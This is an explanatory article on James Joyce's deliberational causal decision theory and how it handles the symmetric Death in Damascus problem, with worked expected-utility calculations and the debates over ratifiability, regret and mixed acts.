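# James Joyce's deliberational causal decision theory and the symmetric Death in Damascus problem

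## The Death in Damascus problem and why it is unstable

Death in Damascus is a problem in decision theory, the study of how a person ought to choose given her beliefs and desires. A man must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has probably predicted his choice and will be waiting for him there. The problem mainly concerns causal decision theory (CDT), which says to choose the act with the highest causal expected utility, roughly a score for how much good the act would do. As the man deliberates, the city with the higher score keeps changing, and some philosophers take this as a reason to amend or abandon CDT. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, James Joyce (2012) argues that CDT needs no amendment, provided the man takes account of everything he can learn from his own deliberation before he chooses.

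### The appointment book

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought the story into philosophy in 1978, in one of the papers that founded CDT. A man runs into Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, and the next day Death knocks at his door there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew they were to meet in Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces the tale back through Somerset Maugham's *Sheppey* (1933) and the title of John O'Hara's *Appointment in Samarra* (1934) to versions from the ninth century and probably earlier.

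Gibbard and Harper turned the tale into a decision problem by supposing that the man knows how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly lists the city he will be in at the appointed time. Death makes the entries weeks ahead, based on highly reliable predictions. So when the man deliberates, tomorrow's entry already exists and he cannot change it. But his choice is strong evidence about what the entry is. If he ends up in Aleppo, the book probably lists Aleppo, and likewise for Damascus.

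Let A be going to Aleppo and D be staying in Damascus. Survival is worth 10 and death is worth 0, and travelling doesn't change these values. Whichever city the man chooses, the probability that Death is there is 0.9.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| A: go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| D: stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

The choice would be trivial if he knew which column he was in, but his best evidence about the column is which row he is about to pick.

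### Two ways of scoring an act

The two main decision theories both score an act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, but they weight those values by different probabilities.

For CDT, one first lists the possible states of the world that the agent's act cannot influence. Here there are two, Death in Aleppo and Death in Damascus, since the book settled the matter weeks ago. The causal expected utility of an act X is then

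U(X) = Σ P(K) · u(X, K),

where K runs over the states, u(X, K) is the value of the outcome that X would bring about in state K, and P(K) is the agent's unconditional probability for K, meaning her degree of belief in it as things stand, without supposing that she does one thing or another. Gibbard and Harper's own version used the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I went to Aleppo, Death would be there". In this case the two versions agree. The man cannot move Death about, so the probability of that conditional is just the probability that Death is in Aleppo.

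Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about outcomes. Its formula differs from the causal one in a single place:

V(X) = Σ P(K | X) · u(X, K).

The probability of each state is now conditional on the act. The letters come from Gibbard and Harper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports that they used V for an act's value as news and U for how effectively it achieves the agent's goals.

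Given that the man goes to Aleppo, Death is there with probability 0.9, so the evidential score of going is V(A) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. The same calculation for staying in Damascus gives V(D) = 1. Neither choice is better news than the other, so an evidentialist can take either.

This tie depends on the assumption that travelling doesn't lower utility. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, also values survival at 10 but subtracts 1 for fleeing to Aleppo. With that deduction and the 0.9 used here, V(A) drops to 0 while V(D) stays at 1. An evidentialist then has a definite reason to stay in Damascus, because Death will probably find her in either city and staying avoids the deduction. The symmetric version removes that reason, and the only difference between the cities for the causal theorist is where Death is likely to be.

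### How the man's expectations change the scores

Calculating the causal score requires the unconditional probability that Death is in Aleppo, which the story does not give. Death has probably predicted the man's choice correctly, so the man's opinion about where Death is should depend on where he thinks he himself will go.

Call the latter his act probability. An act probability is the agent's own degree of belief, while she is still deliberating, that she will perform a given act. Write p for the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo, which leaves 1 − p for Damascus. There are two ways for Death to be in Aleppo. Either the man goes there and Death has predicted him correctly, or the man stays in Damascus and Death has got him wrong. Adding these up gives

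P(Death in Aleppo) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The probability that Death is in Damascus is whatever remains, 0.9 − 0.8p. Going to Aleppo pays 10 if Death is in Damascus and nothing otherwise, and staying pays 10 if Death is in Aleppo and nothing otherwise. So

U(A) = 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 9 − 8p

U(D) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p.

The first score falls as p rises and the second climbs at the same rate.

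| p, the man's probability of going to Aleppo | P(Death in Aleppo) | U(A) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

Suppose the man initially thinks he will probably stay in Damascus, with a probability of p = 0.3 that he will go to Aleppo. Then Death is probably in Damascus too, and Aleppo scores 6.6 against 3.4 for Damascus. He notices this and starts to pack, which should make him raise p. If p rises to 0.8, Death is probably in Aleppo, Damascus scores 7.4 against 2.6, and he has reason to stay. Armendt describes the same back-and-forth in terms of what the book lists. Each new leaning is fresh evidence about the entry, and the revision it prompts undoes that leaning. If the man is certain that he will go to Aleppo, Damascus wins by 9 to 1, and if he is certain that he will stay, Aleppo wins by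 the same margin. The cities tie only at p = 0.5, where Joyce thinks deliberation should come to rest.

Decision theorists call this instability. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, defines an unstable theory as one whose recommendations can change as you change your mind about which choice you'll make. EDT is stable in this sense. The man's evidential scores are both 1 at every value of p, because V evaluates each act on the supposition that he performs it, so his current guess about what he will do makes no difference. In the table above, 1 is also the causal score of Aleppo when he is sure to go there and of Damascus when he is sure to stay. An evidentialist compares those two entries, which belong to different states of belief. Joyce regards this as the basic mistake in EDT, because it assesses each act as if the agent were certain to perform it, when he can be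 certain of at most one. CDT compares the acts within a single row of the table, but the man moves between rows as his beliefs about his choice change.

The same trouble can arise without a supernatural predictor, as an example from Gallow shows. A time traveller wants to save the library of Alexandria. She knows that one of two Roman generals has orders to start the fire, and she knows from the history books that the library burns. Whichever general she stops, the other must have had the orders, and she should have stopped him instead. Gallow calls a choice between two options self-frustrating when the agent knows that whichever option she takes, the other would have been better. The man in Damascus would face such a choice if Death never erred. If Death errs one time in ten, he can only be fairly confident that the other city would have been better.

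The derivation relies on two assumptions. The first is that a deliberating agent can have act probabilities at all. Isaac Levi denied this. He held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so a person deciding what to do has no degree of belief about what she will do. A related worry is that a standard way to measure someone's degree of belief is to see what bets she would accept, and a bet on her own next act can change that act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce replies that a deliberator may sensibly assign probabilities to any event, including her own acts. The measurement problem seems to be a reason to stop using bets to measure such beliefs, but it is hard to see how it could show that nobody has them, since someone who has started to leave surely has some opinion about whether she will.

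The other assumption is that the figure of 0.9 stays fixed while p changes. Joyce (2009) calls this free updating in his conference slides *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. The agent treats a change in her act probabilities as something she has learned about herself, and keeps her probabilities for states given acts unchanged. Joyce contrasts this with a constrained rule that holds fixed the probabilities of acts given states. For a related case, he was inclined towards the constrained rule but had no principled argument against the free one. The choice of rule makes little difference for the man in Damascus, because under either one, the more he expects to go to Aleppo, the more he must expect Death to be there.

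### Ratifiability

The same difficulty shows up without any story about shifting beliefs, if one asks how each act would look to someone who had settled on it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea of a ratifiable decision as part of his evidential theory, and causal theorists have adapted it. In Joyce's version, an act is ratifiable if it still has maximal causal expected utility on the supposition that one has irrevocably decided on it. In symbols, X is ratifiable when

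U(X | decide on X) ≥ U(Y | decide on X)

for every alternative Y. The supposition changes the probabilities of the states, and both acts then get their scores from those changed probabilities.

If a firm decision is as good a sign of Death's whereabouts as the journey itself, then once the man decides on Aleppo, Death is there with probability 0.9. Going scores 1 and staying in Damascus would score 9, so Aleppo is not ratifiable. If he decides on Damascus, the scores are reversed, so Damascus is not ratifiable either. Whichever city he decides on, he will wish he had decided on the other. Causal decision theorists disagree about whether an unratifiable act is irrational.

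The calculation uses the 0.9 but not p, so a reader who shares some of Levi's doubts about act probabilities still faces a problem if she is willing to reason from the supposition of a decision.

### Why Newcomb's problem is different

CDT was developed in response to another puzzle about prediction, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and has left it empty otherwise. EDT favours taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million, while CDT favours taking both.

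Here too, the agent's beliefs about what she will do affect her beliefs about the state of the world. The surer she is that she will take both boxes, the surer she should be that the opaque one is empty. But taking both is better by $1,000 whether or not the million is there, so its causal score stays $1,000 ahead however likely she thinks she is to take both. Becoming more confident that she will take both never gives her a reason to do otherwise, and Armendt notes that her deliberation can converge on that act.

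Joyce thinks Newcomb's problem misled people about CDT because one act does better in every state. In such a case, it makes no difference whether the agent's probabilities are up to date, and causal theorists began to talk as though only her initial opinions mattered. This could easily give the impression that CDT forbids an agent to treat her own inclinations as evidence. In Death in Damascus, no act does better in every state, and the man's inclinations are his best evidence about where Death will be.

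### What is the man supposed to do?

CDT does not seem to contradict itself when it ranks Aleppo above Damascus at one time and Damascus above Aleppo at another. The two rankings depend on different beliefs, and for any one value of p the formula yields one consistent ranking. That may be little comfort to an agent whose evidence changes each time he takes CDT's recommendation into account.

Khan reports a different verdict as the received view, namely that in the symmetric case neither simple EDT nor simple CDT determines which act is correct. This description fits EDT, whose two scores tie whatever the man expects, but it fits CDT less well. If CDT consists only of the formula for U and the instruction to maximise it, the man gets a definite answer at every value of p except 0.5, but the answer changes once he accepts it. Gallow considers this instability a serious problem in itself, because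 a permission that lapses as soon as anyone uses it is not a genuine permission.

Armendt accepts that the right act depends on where deliberation ends. If the man gets tired or is interrupted, he should do whatever looks best given his beliefs at that moment. This position is coherent, but it implies that two men with the same evidence about Death and the same wish to live could rightly go to different cities because one stopped thinking a minute earlier. It remains open whether CDT gives the man contradictory advice, no advice, or advice that depends on when he stops thinking.

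## Joyce's account: deliberate until the two cities tie, then pick

Joyce thinks the advice to the man seems contradictory only because people treat every evaluation of the cities as an instruction to go to one of them. On his account, the man should evaluate the cities at every stage of his deliberation, but he shouldn't act on an evaluation until it reflects everything he can readily learn. At that point the cities will tie, and he may go to either.

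Joyce's general theory is set out in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), and his later work on this problem relies on it. The book's main technical result is a representation theorem, which shows, roughly, that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be treated as maximising expected utility. It covers both CDT and Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory as special cases. Joyce discusses unstable decisions in his 2009 conference slides and mainly in his 2012 paper. Most of that paper is about Murder Lesion, which Andy Egan proposed in 2007 as a counterexample to CDT. Joyce calls it an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, and near the end he explicitly extends his verdict to Death in Damascus. He gives no figures for the man in Damascus, but his rules apply directly.

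### Evaluating an act and acting on the evaluation

Egan took CDT to require that an agent always do whatever has the highest causal expected utility by her current beliefs. Joyce replaces this requirement with two principles. Current Evaluation requires an agent to score her acts at any given time by her beliefs at that time, but it implies nothing about what she should do. Full Information allows her to act on those scores only if the beliefs behind them incorporate all the evidence that is freely available to her and relevant to what her acts are likely to cause.

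Joyce's example is a Blackjack player who has a seven showing and hasn't looked at her face-down card. She should stand if her cards total 17 or more and ask for another card if they total 16 or less. Without looking, she puts her chance of having at least 17 at 0.4, so asking for another card has the higher expected payoff. Her calculation is correct, but she would be foolish to act on it when she could look at the card first and lose nothing by it.

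Suppose the man in Damascus is 80 per cent confident that he will go to Aleppo, so p = 0.8. Aleppo then scores 2.6 and Damascus 7.4, and by Current Evaluation those are the right scores for him to give. But he has just learned that he rates Damascus much higher, and the scores do not yet reflect this. If this information bears on where Death is, acting on the scores would mean ignoring relevant evidence.

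The analogy is imperfect in one respect, because a player who looks at her card learns her total, whereas the man will end up less sure where Death is than when he started. That doesn't seem to count against Joyce, since new evidence can rightly make someone less confident. The man was confident that Death was in Aleppo only because he expected to go there himself, and he now has a reason to doubt that he will.

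### Why only a tie will do

Two further premises explain why the scores are evidence about Death. The first is that if the man thinks he is free to do what he wants, finding that one city scores higher should make him more confident that he will end up there (unless he is already certain of it). Joyce reasons that a higher score makes an agent favour an act more, and that an agent who believes she controls what she does will expect to do what she favours.

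The second premise is that this confidence is evidence about Death's location. It would be false if a lottery that gave Damascus seven chances in ten had determined the entry in Death's book. Aleppo would then score 7 against 3 for Damascus however long the man deliberated, and he should go there. Joyce makes the same point about Murder Lesion. When an agent's inclinations are not evidence about the state of the world, CDT does recommend a single act, and it is the right one.

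Suppose the man has used all his free evidence and Aleppo still scores higher. Noticing this should make him more confident that he will go to Aleppo, and therefore that Death is there. So he had not used all his free evidence, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument rules out a lead for Damascus. Learning the scores leaves his beliefs unchanged only if the cities tie, which happens only at p = 0.5.

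The 2009 slides give a shorter argument for the same conclusion. Joyce adds a condition called Belief in Rationality, which lets an agent act on her scores only if they are consistent with her being confident that she will do what scores highest. Aleppo scores highest only when p is below 0.5, that is, only while the man thinks he probably won't go there, so he can't then be confident that he will do what scores highest. At the tie he can be certain of it, because both cities score highest.

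Joyce accepts that a perfectly rational man couldn't learn anything from his scores, because they follow logically from beliefs and values he already has. But he replies that such a man would never be at p = 0.8, because there he would be regarding himself as free while expecting to do what he judged worse. Perfectly rational agents are always at the tie already, and only imperfect ones have to reason their way to it. In his slides, Joyce calls talk of deliberation a "crutch" and says that equilibrium is what matters.

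Much therefore depends on the premise about freedom. If the man believed that some force would drag him to Aleppo whatever he preferred, he could stay at p = 0.8 while rating Damascus much higher. Joyce doubts that someone in that position still has a decision to make. His doubt seems right for compulsion but less clearly right for weakness of will. A frightened man might think it quite likely that he will flee to Aleppo even after judging Damascus better, yet he would surely still be deciding what to do.

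### Working towards the tie

Joyce borrows a model from Brian Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) to describe how an imperfect agent reaches the tie. In each round, the agent scores each act by her current beliefs about the state of the world, then uses the scores to revise her act probabilities, and with them her beliefs about the state. She stops when another round would change nothing, and her beliefs are then in deliberational equilibrium.

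The second step compares each act with the status quo, the average of the acts' scores weighted by how likely the agent thinks she is to perform them. For the man in Damascus, this is

status quo = p × U(A) + (1 − p) × U(D).

Joyce requires the revision to "seek the good". It must raise the probability of any act that scores above the status quo, lower the probability of any act that scores below it, and leave the rest alone. It also mustn't cut a below-average act to zero at a stroke, since an act that looks poor now may look better later. Beyond that, he thinks the details of the rule matter little. The example he gives is

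new p = p × U(A) / status quo,

on a scale where the worst outcome is worth 0, as death is here. At p = 0.8, the status quo is 0.8 × 2.6 + 0.2 × 7.4 = 3.56. Aleppo scores below that, so its probability should fall, and it falls to 0.8 × 2.6 / 3.56, or about 0.584. The man then scores the cities again with his new beliefs.

| Round | p | P(Death in Aleppo) | U(A) | U(D) | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
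| Start | 0.8 | 0.74 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 3.56 |
| 1 | 0.584 | 0.567 | 4.33 | 5.67 | 4.89 |
| 2 | 0.517 | 0.514 | 4.86 | 5.14 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 4.97 | 5.03 | 5.00 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With these payoffs and a 0.9 predictor, each round divides p's distance from 0.5 by the current status quo. The distance starts at 0.3, drops to 0.3 / 3.56 = 0.084, and soon shrinks to about a fifth of its previous size each round. Damascus stays slightly ahead throughout, so the man moves towards the tie without changing his mind about which city is better.

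The rule fails if the man starts out certain that he will go to Aleppo. The status quo is then 1, and dividing by 1 leaves his probability of going to Aleppo unchanged. Damascus scores 9, but its probability is zero, and zero times 9 is still zero. The rule can change his probabilities only if he starts with at least a little doubt about what he will do.

Other rules that seek the good can make p oscillate. Suppose the man changes p by one eighth of the difference between the two scores. From 0.8 he goes to 0.2, where Aleppo leads by 7.4 to 2.6, then back to 0.8, and so on forever. Armendt notes that rules which work in separate rounds can oscillate like this, and that convergence is guaranteed under plausible further conditions, such as adjustments that get smaller over time. So the requirement to seek the good means that a man with some doubt can settle only at 0.5, but it doesn't ensure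 that he gets there. If Joyce is right that the equilibrium matters and the route to it does not, this does little harm to his argument about what the man should believe, though it matters more to a man who is trying to use the model to make up his mind.

### A belief, a coin toss and a permission

The 0.5 at equilibrium is the man's degree of belief that he will go to Aleppo, so Joyce's view is not advice to toss a fair coin. The man must be evenly divided about whether he will go, because otherwise he still has evidence to use.

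In the slides, Joyce compares this with an idea of the game theorist Robert Aumann. An equilibrium in a game often assigns probabilities to a player's possible moves. Aumann takes these to be the other player's beliefs about what she will do, so nobody needs to randomise. Joyce wants something similar for a person deciding alone, though he admits this is difficult because there is no other player. He suggests that an act probability at equilibrium measures how strongly the agent is motivated towards the act, and is no longer a straightforward prediction. The man would believe that people with his motives go to Aleppo half the time, without necessarily giving himself a one-half chance of going. In the 2012 paper, Joyce describes an act probability as the agent's estimate of how likely she is to perform the act. This simpler reading fits the calculation better, because the man works out where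 Death is from a prediction of where he himself will be.

The man could also let a chance device with fixed odds, such as a coin, select the city. Decision theorists call this a mixed act. If the device sends him to Aleppo with probability q, then at equilibrium the mixed act scores q × 5 + (1 − q) × 5, which is 5 whatever q is. Tossing a coin of any bias is therefore exactly as good as just going to Aleppo, so Joyce permits it but doesn't require it. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, contrasts this view with a proposal from Arntzenius and Wallace in which deliberation ends in a mixed decision, and tentatively sides with Joyce.

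The permission to go to either city comes from the tied scores, not from the even odds. This is hard to see in Damascus because everything there is symmetrical, but it is clear in Murder Lesion. In Joyce's version, someone is aiming a gun at a despot and wants only what is best for the country. One person in five has a brain lesion. Eight in ten people with the lesion can bring themselves to shoot, but they always miss. One in ten people without it shoot, and they always hit. Killing the despot is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30 because he retaliates against the country, and not shooting is worth 0.

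The agent's probability for the lesion is 0.2 at first, so shooting scores 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 and beats refraining, which scores 0. Egan concluded that CDT tells her to shoot, which he considered plainly irrational, since most people who shoot have the lesion and miss. Joyce replies that she hasn't yet used all her evidence. Once she finds that she favours shooting, she should raise her probability that she will shoot, and so her probability that she has the lesion. Shooting scores 10 − 40 × P(lesion), so she reaches equilibrium when P(lesion) is 0.25 and both options score 0.

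Her probability of shooting needn't be one half at the tie. If she holds fixed how likely the lesion is given each act, as the man holds Death's reliability fixed at 0.9, she reaches the tie when she is about 32 per cent confident that she will shoot. She then thinks she is about twice as likely to refrain as to shoot, but she has no better reason to refrain. Joyce says she may do either, or toss a coin of any bias. He maintains this no matter how strong the link is between shooting and the lesion, just as the man's tie stays at p = 0.5 no matter how reliable Death is.

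### Picking

Being indifferent between the cities doesn't settle which one the man goes to. Further deliberation can't break the tie, because a city's score drops as soon as he starts to favour it, which brings him back to indifference.

Joyce resolves the tie by picking, which he explains in a footnote. To pick is to select one of several equally desirable options by a process whose result doesn't reflect any reason for preferring it. His standard example is tossing a coin after irrevocably committing to the result, but the man could also set off in whichever direction his camel happened to be facing. Picking saves him from the fate of Buridan's ass, which could never choose between two equally attractive haystacks.

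By 2018, Joyce was describing picking as "inherently arational", a phrase Gallow quotes in a review of the book where it appeared, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*. As Gallow explains it, rational deliberation ends with the tie and some other process takes over. During that process, the man may notice that he is heading for Aleppo and come to think Damascus is the better choice, but this no longer restarts deliberation. The pick also has to be irrevocable. In the 2012 paper, Joyce says that an agent who could take back her decision would be led straight back to equilibrium. Once the man has picked a city, he will regret his choice, but Joyce denies that this makes the pick irrational.

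Joyce can use picking to answer the complaint that a permission is useless if it lapses as soon as anyone uses it. The man's permission depends on his beliefs at the tie, and he uses it without evaluating the cities again. The drawback is that the last step, which decides which city he goes to, lies outside rational deliberation.

### The 2018 chapter

Joyce returned to these problems in *Deliberation and Stability in Newcomb Problems and Pseudo-Newcomb Problems*, a chapter in Arif Ahmed's collection *Newcomb's Problem*. According to Jack Spencer's review, also titled *Newcomb's Problem*, the chapter's two main claims are that rationality requires agents to reach a certain psychological equilibrium before they decide, and that CDT never gives bad recommendations to agents who have reached it. Both are close to Joyce's 2012 position. The chapter also sets five conditions for a decision to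 count as a Newcomb problem, because Joyce thinks philosophers have often been unclear about which problem they were discussing.

The more important extension is to unstable problems with a third option. In an example of Spencer's, a reliable predictor puts $100 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to take, and an envelope holds $40. If the predictor expects the agent to take the envelope, a fair coin decides which box gets the money. At Joyce's equilibrium, the agent is 50 per cent confident that the money is in either box, so each box is worth $50 to her. She may take either box but not the envelope. The agent can therefore rule out some options at equilibrium and pick among the rest.

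Gallow presents the chapter using a case with two vials, one of which contains poison. A predictor who is right 60 per cent of the time has put the poison in the vial she expects the agent to drink. For a tiny fee, the agent may let a coin select the vial, and the predictor can't foresee how it will land. Many people would pay, since the coin gives a 50 per cent chance of survival and those who choose a vial themselves survive only 40 per cent of the time. On Joyce's account, paying is a mistake, because at equilibrium the agent considers each vial 50 per cent likely to be safe and so has nothing to gain from the coin.

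The recommendation changes if the agent must first decide whether to use the coin, and would pick a vial later if she declined. She knows that her later pick would have a 60 per cent chance of matching the prediction, and her present decision affects whether she makes that pick, so CDT now recommends paying. Joyce suggests that people who want to pay in the original case are confusing it with this one. The coin would make a much larger difference for the man in Damascus. If he could commit himself today to tossing a coin that Death couldn't foresee, he would have a 50 per cent chance of survival, against 10 per cent if he left himself to pick a city tomorrow.

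## Disagreements among causal decision theorists: regret, coin tosses and when to stop deliberating

Many philosophers who accept CDT reject Joyce's way of applying it to the man in Damascus. Some think he must not choose a city he knows he will regret choosing. Others dispute what it means for him to end up evenly divided between the two cities, or whether he has to reach that point before acting. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon says it is an open problem how causal theorists should respond to pure decision instability.

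### Choosing what one will regret

Whichever city the man picks, he will regret it as soon as the pick is final. William Harper, Paul Weirich and J. H. Sobel conclude that he cannot rationally choose either, because, as Joyce presents their position, only a ratifiable act can be a rational choice. The position is appealing because if someone can tell in advance that her better-informed self will consider an act a mistake, that seems a good reason not to do it. Once the man has decided on Aleppo, for example, he has new evidence, given which Death is 90 per cent likely to be there.

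This would leave the man with no rational choice if the two cities were his only options, but Harper suggests a third option, tossing a fair coin. Suppose Death can't foresee how the coin will land, and deciding to toss it leaves the man thinking that Death is equally likely to be in either city. Once he has decided to toss, tossing and simply going to either city all score 5, so he has no reason to wish he had decided differently. Tossing the coin is therefore ratifiable, although going to either city is not. Whether he can use the coin depends on the details of the story. Armendt mentions a version by Weirich in which Death would know about the coin and come to find the man wherever he was. Armendt also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it.

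Frank Arntzenius, another causal theorist, holds that anyone who can foresee that she will regret a decision is not fully rational. He connects this with a principle called Weak Desire Reflection, which says that if a person's desires will change only because she learns something, then how much she wants an act now should equal the average of how much she expects to want it later. The principle is plausible because her later self is like a friend who shares her values and knows more, and it is sensible to listen to such a friend.

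In his 2012 paper, Joyce accepts Weak Desire Reflection but denies that it rules out foreseeable regret. (His 2009 slides had said that the principle fails in some versions of Murder Lesion.) He imagines someone about to eat a bhut jolokia, an extremely hot pepper, who hears from an expert that she will regret it. The warning lowers the score of eating the pepper below that of leaving it alone, so she shouldn't eat it. For Joyce, foreseen regret makes an act impermissible only when it lowers the act's current score below that of an alternative. The man in Damascus knows that he would regret either city equally, so his foreseen regret doesn't lower either city's score below the other's.

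The calculation at the tie shows how the scores include regret. The man thinks he is equally likely to decide on either city, so

U(A) = P(decide on A) × U(A | decide on A) + P(decide on D) × U(A | decide on D)

= 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.

The 1 is Aleppo's score once he has decided to go there, and the 9 is its score once he has decided to stay. Damascus has the same two terms in the opposite order, so it also scores 5. Making the coin available changes nothing, since Aleppo would still score 5 if he decided to toss it. The first term already lowers Aleppo's score to reflect the regret he would feel about deciding to go there. Joyce argues that lowering the score again because Aleppo is unratifiable would be double counting, and so would raising the coin's score because tossing it is ratifiable. Deciding to toss the coin would give the man no evidence about where Death is, so he wouldn't regret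 the decision, but this does not make tossing it any more likely to save him.

Joyce also asks whether the man's regret would be warranted, meaning it would still be appropriate if he knew all the relevant facts about the state of the world. Regret over going to Aleppo is warranted only if Death is in Aleppo, and at the tie the man considers this 50 per cent likely. He is certain he will regret whichever city he picks. But he is also certain his regret over one of the cities would be unwarranted, and he can't tell which.

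The arithmetic is sound, but a defender of ratifiability could object that the 9 comes from a case in which the man decides to stay, so it is strange to count it in favour of going to Aleppo. She could also point out that, given that he decides on Aleppo, his regret has a 90 per cent chance of being warranted. Joyce has to reply that this conditional probability is the wrong one to use, because deciding on Aleppo does nothing to bring Death there. That seems a fair reply to people who accept CDT, since they reason in the same way about Newcomb's problem. Still, the charge of double counting works only against someone who wants to adjust an act's score, and not against someone who thinks that a rational choice must have the highest score and also be ratifiable.

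An example from Anil Gupta, which Joyce discusses in a footnote, is more damaging to that combined requirement. An agent can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or not smoke at all. People inclined to choose cigars would do slightly better with cigarettes, people inclined to choose cigarettes would do slightly better with cigars, and both groups would be much worse off not smoking. People inclined not to smoke would be slightly worse off if they did. The only ratifiable option is not to smoke. But if the agent is almost sure that she will smoke, she thinks abstaining would probably turn out very badly, and it would be foolish to abstain just because it is ratifiable. A weaker rule would use ratifiability only to break ties, which would favour the coin in Damascus without lowering expected utility. Plommer thinks a counterexample of Egan's defeats this rule too.

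### What it means to be evenly divided

Causal theorists who accept that deliberation settles where the two cities have equal expected utility still disagree about what the man has done by reaching that point. The disagreement is easier to see when the cities' payoffs differ slightly. Suppose that, as in Khan's version, travelling lowers the man's utility by 1, so that going to Aleppo has utility 9 if he lives and −1 if he dies. If Death is still 90 per cent reliable, the cities have equal expected utility when the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45, which means that the man's probability p of going there is 0.4375.

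For Arntzenius, the decision is having that degree of belief at the end of deliberation. Armendt explains that Arntzenius takes performing a mixed act to be acting while having the corresponding beliefs about what one will do. On this view, the man should end his deliberation 43.75 per cent confident that he will go to Aleppo. Making this decision gives him no new evidence about Death, so he has no reason to regret it. One drawback is that decision theory then assesses his beliefs about his acts instead of the acts themselves. Plommer doubts that this gets rid of regret, because the man must eventually go to one of the cities and will then wish he had gone to the other.

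Joyce treats 0.4375 as the man's degree of belief before he picks, and the man need not pick with those odds. Khan says Joyce's framework prescribes a mixed act with the equilibrium odds, but Joyce's 2012 paper only permits it.

Khan contrasts this with the models of Brian Skyrms and Simon Huttegger, in which the man can only go or stay, and is undecided if deliberation leaves him uncertain which he will do. That seems the most natural description of someone who is 43.75 per cent confident that he will go to Aleppo. In his slides, Joyce counts reaching equilibrium as making up one's mind, which is hard to accept while the man still doesn't know where he is going. But calling him undecided doesn't help him, since further deliberation won't change anything and he has to be somewhere tomorrow. Joyce's account at least includes a further step, picking, that gets him to a city.

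The slides also give reasons for not relying on mixed acts to solve the problem. There could be a penalty for randomising, and someone who tosses a coin can often ignore the result. Joyce also argues that a coin does not prevent regret if the agent isn't already at equilibrium. In the original problem at p = 0.8, Aleppo scores 2.6 and Damascus 7.4. A fair coin scores 5 if the toss is unconnected with where Death is and deciding on it doesn't change the man's beliefs about Death. He would then prefer staying in Damascus to tossing the coin. When the two cities tie, he no longer has this preference, but he is also just as content to go straight to either city.

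These calculations average the scores of the two cities, which is correct only if how the coin lands is unrelated to where Death is. Plommer argues that Arntzenius uses the same average even for predictors who can foresee which act a mixed decision will lead to. He illustrates the mistake with a bet about pets. An animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be cats or dogs. An even-odds bet that Tim is a cat would be fair, and so would one that he is a dog. But if you agree to bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose, because brothers are the same species.

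The same thing happens in Damascus if Death can foresee the man's destination with 90 per cent reliability even when a coin selects it. Once the man has decided to toss a fair coin, he thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, so tossing scores 1. But he also thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo and staying in Damascus each score 5. A biased coin doesn't help. If it sends him to Aleppo with probability q, tossing it scores 1, Aleppo scores 9 − 8q and Damascus scores 1 + 8q, so both cities score higher than tossing whenever q is strictly between 0 and 1. No mixed act is therefore ratifiable against this kind of predictor, and neither Harper's coin nor Arntzenius's mixed decision can prevent regret.

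Plommer finds the same mistake in Joyce's claim that every mixed act is permissible, but thinks Joyce can give up that claim without much loss. Joyce argues that the man should move to the tie because anywhere else, his beliefs conflict with his confidence that he will do what scores highest. This argument doesn't depend on how good it would be to toss a coin. Plommer adds that if no act is ratifiable, ratifiability can't be a requirement of rationality, because nobody is obliged to do the impossible.

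When the man notices himself saddling the camel, he will become more confident that he is going to Aleppo and start to prefer staying. Plommer sees two ways he could still get there. His beliefs might stay at the tie until his choice is irrevocable, which Plommer finds implausible, or he might carry out his decision despite now thinking it the worse one. Joyce requires the pick to be irrevocable, but this solves the problem only if the man can commit himself before he notices which way he is going.

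### Whether one must reach the tie

Armendt denies that the man has to reach the tie, since he may act on whatever looks best when he stops deliberating. Armendt calls this "unadorned" CDT and does not think its changing recommendations make it unreliable. He compares it to an adviser who changes his advice as he receives relevant information, rather than wavering for no reason.

On this view, Full Information is an addition to CDT. It may be excellent advice, but one can apply the theory without it, and it gives no guidance when deliberating means giving something up. Armendt points out that it nearly always does, if only because one could be doing something else. He suggests that it is rational to seek more information when doing so has at least as much expected utility as acting now. In reply to a similar charge, Joyce argues that Full Information is already part of CDT, because the theory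 requires agents to use their best information about what their acts are likely to cause.

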